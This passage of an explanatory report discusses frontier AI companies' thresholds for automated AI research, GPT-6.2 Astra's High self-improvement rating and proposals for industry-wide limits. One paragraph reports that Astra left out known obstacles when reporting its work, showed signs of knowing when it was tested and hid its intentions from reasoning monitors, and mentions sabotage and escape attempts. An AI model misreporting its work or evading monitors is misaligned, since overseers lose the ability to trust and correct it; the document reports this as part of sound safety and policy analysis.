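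A level based on the pace of progress has a different weakness, because a company may recognise that it has reached the level only after a lot of progress has happened. OpenAI's test of speed requires a fivefold acceleration to last for several months. If "several" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the test was met. OpenAI could act sooner if it recognised that the model was a superhuman research scientist. Anthropic's rule accounts for this by counting expected as well as observed progress.

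Rules that apply before public release may also miss a model that does its most important work inside the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addresses this by requiring safety reviews for both public releases and large internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for AI research.

### What the "High" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra means

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement. In July, none of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached it. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

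The rating means that Astra could be a very useful assistant to AI researchers, not that it can design its own successor, which would be much closer to the Critical level. OpenAI based the rating on five tests of research engineering in which people had already set the goals.

OpenAI's October figures, from before the release of GPT-6.2, show that its agents were still far from working alone. The company estimated that they could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded far more often at tasks that involved monitoring a training run (79%) than at those that involved launching one (35%).

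OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Taken literally, six people with agents are worth ten without them, so the agents add about two thirds of a colleague for each person. But people who have reorganised their work around agents would find it hard to lose them suddenly, so their answers could overstate the agents' value.

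Astra's rating shows why a rule for AI research needs its own tests. A rule based only on OpenAI's index of general capability would have treated Astra and Sol almost alike.

Some of Astra's other results bear on whether people could supervise it as a researcher. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI has responded with more monitoring and stronger containment for internal training and tests. Zvi, the newsletter's author, doubts that these measures would be enough when it mattered most, though he accepts that current monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

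### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra, quoted by thezvi, read METR's study as showing that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic agreed in its stock-market filing, though it had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold on its own.

A safety rule that applies only when a single new model doubles the pace of a company's research could never take effect, however much the research speeds up over time. If five models in a row each make research 15% faster, together they double its pace (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), though no single model comes close to doing so.

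Anthropic reached its threshold for the pace of research while people were still making the most important contributions. The warning came before AI had overtaken human designers, and it didn't depend on AI reaching general ability. But outsiders had to rely on a heavily redacted study and a short statement to investors, so the warning was much clearer to Anthropic than to anyone else.

### Proposals for rules across the industry

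The RAND researchers propose policies that they think would work well whether automated research advances quickly or slowly. Sarma and colleagues also say governments would first need to know how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI's ideas. The industry doesn't systematically report any of this.

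The last of these would be the most useful for judging the hypothesis. If AI wrote 95% of a company's code but people came up with every important idea, people would still be the better designers. If AI also came up with half of the ideas that led to improvements, it would be much closer to overtaking them.

OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to publish such indicators. It adds that publishing its own figures doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency-based measures, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments.

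It is hard to decide where to set such a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has started a project on the subject, notes that there is no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* with 23 recommendations that they call "low-regret", meaning the policies would be worth having even if automation turned out to matter less than the employees feared.

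Altman and Brockman have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce them. For the first limit, they suggest focusing on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve.

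The proposed limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. Perplexity alone would be a poor warning of superhuman design skill. A model could spend months practising AI research through reinforcement learning and become a far better researcher while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.
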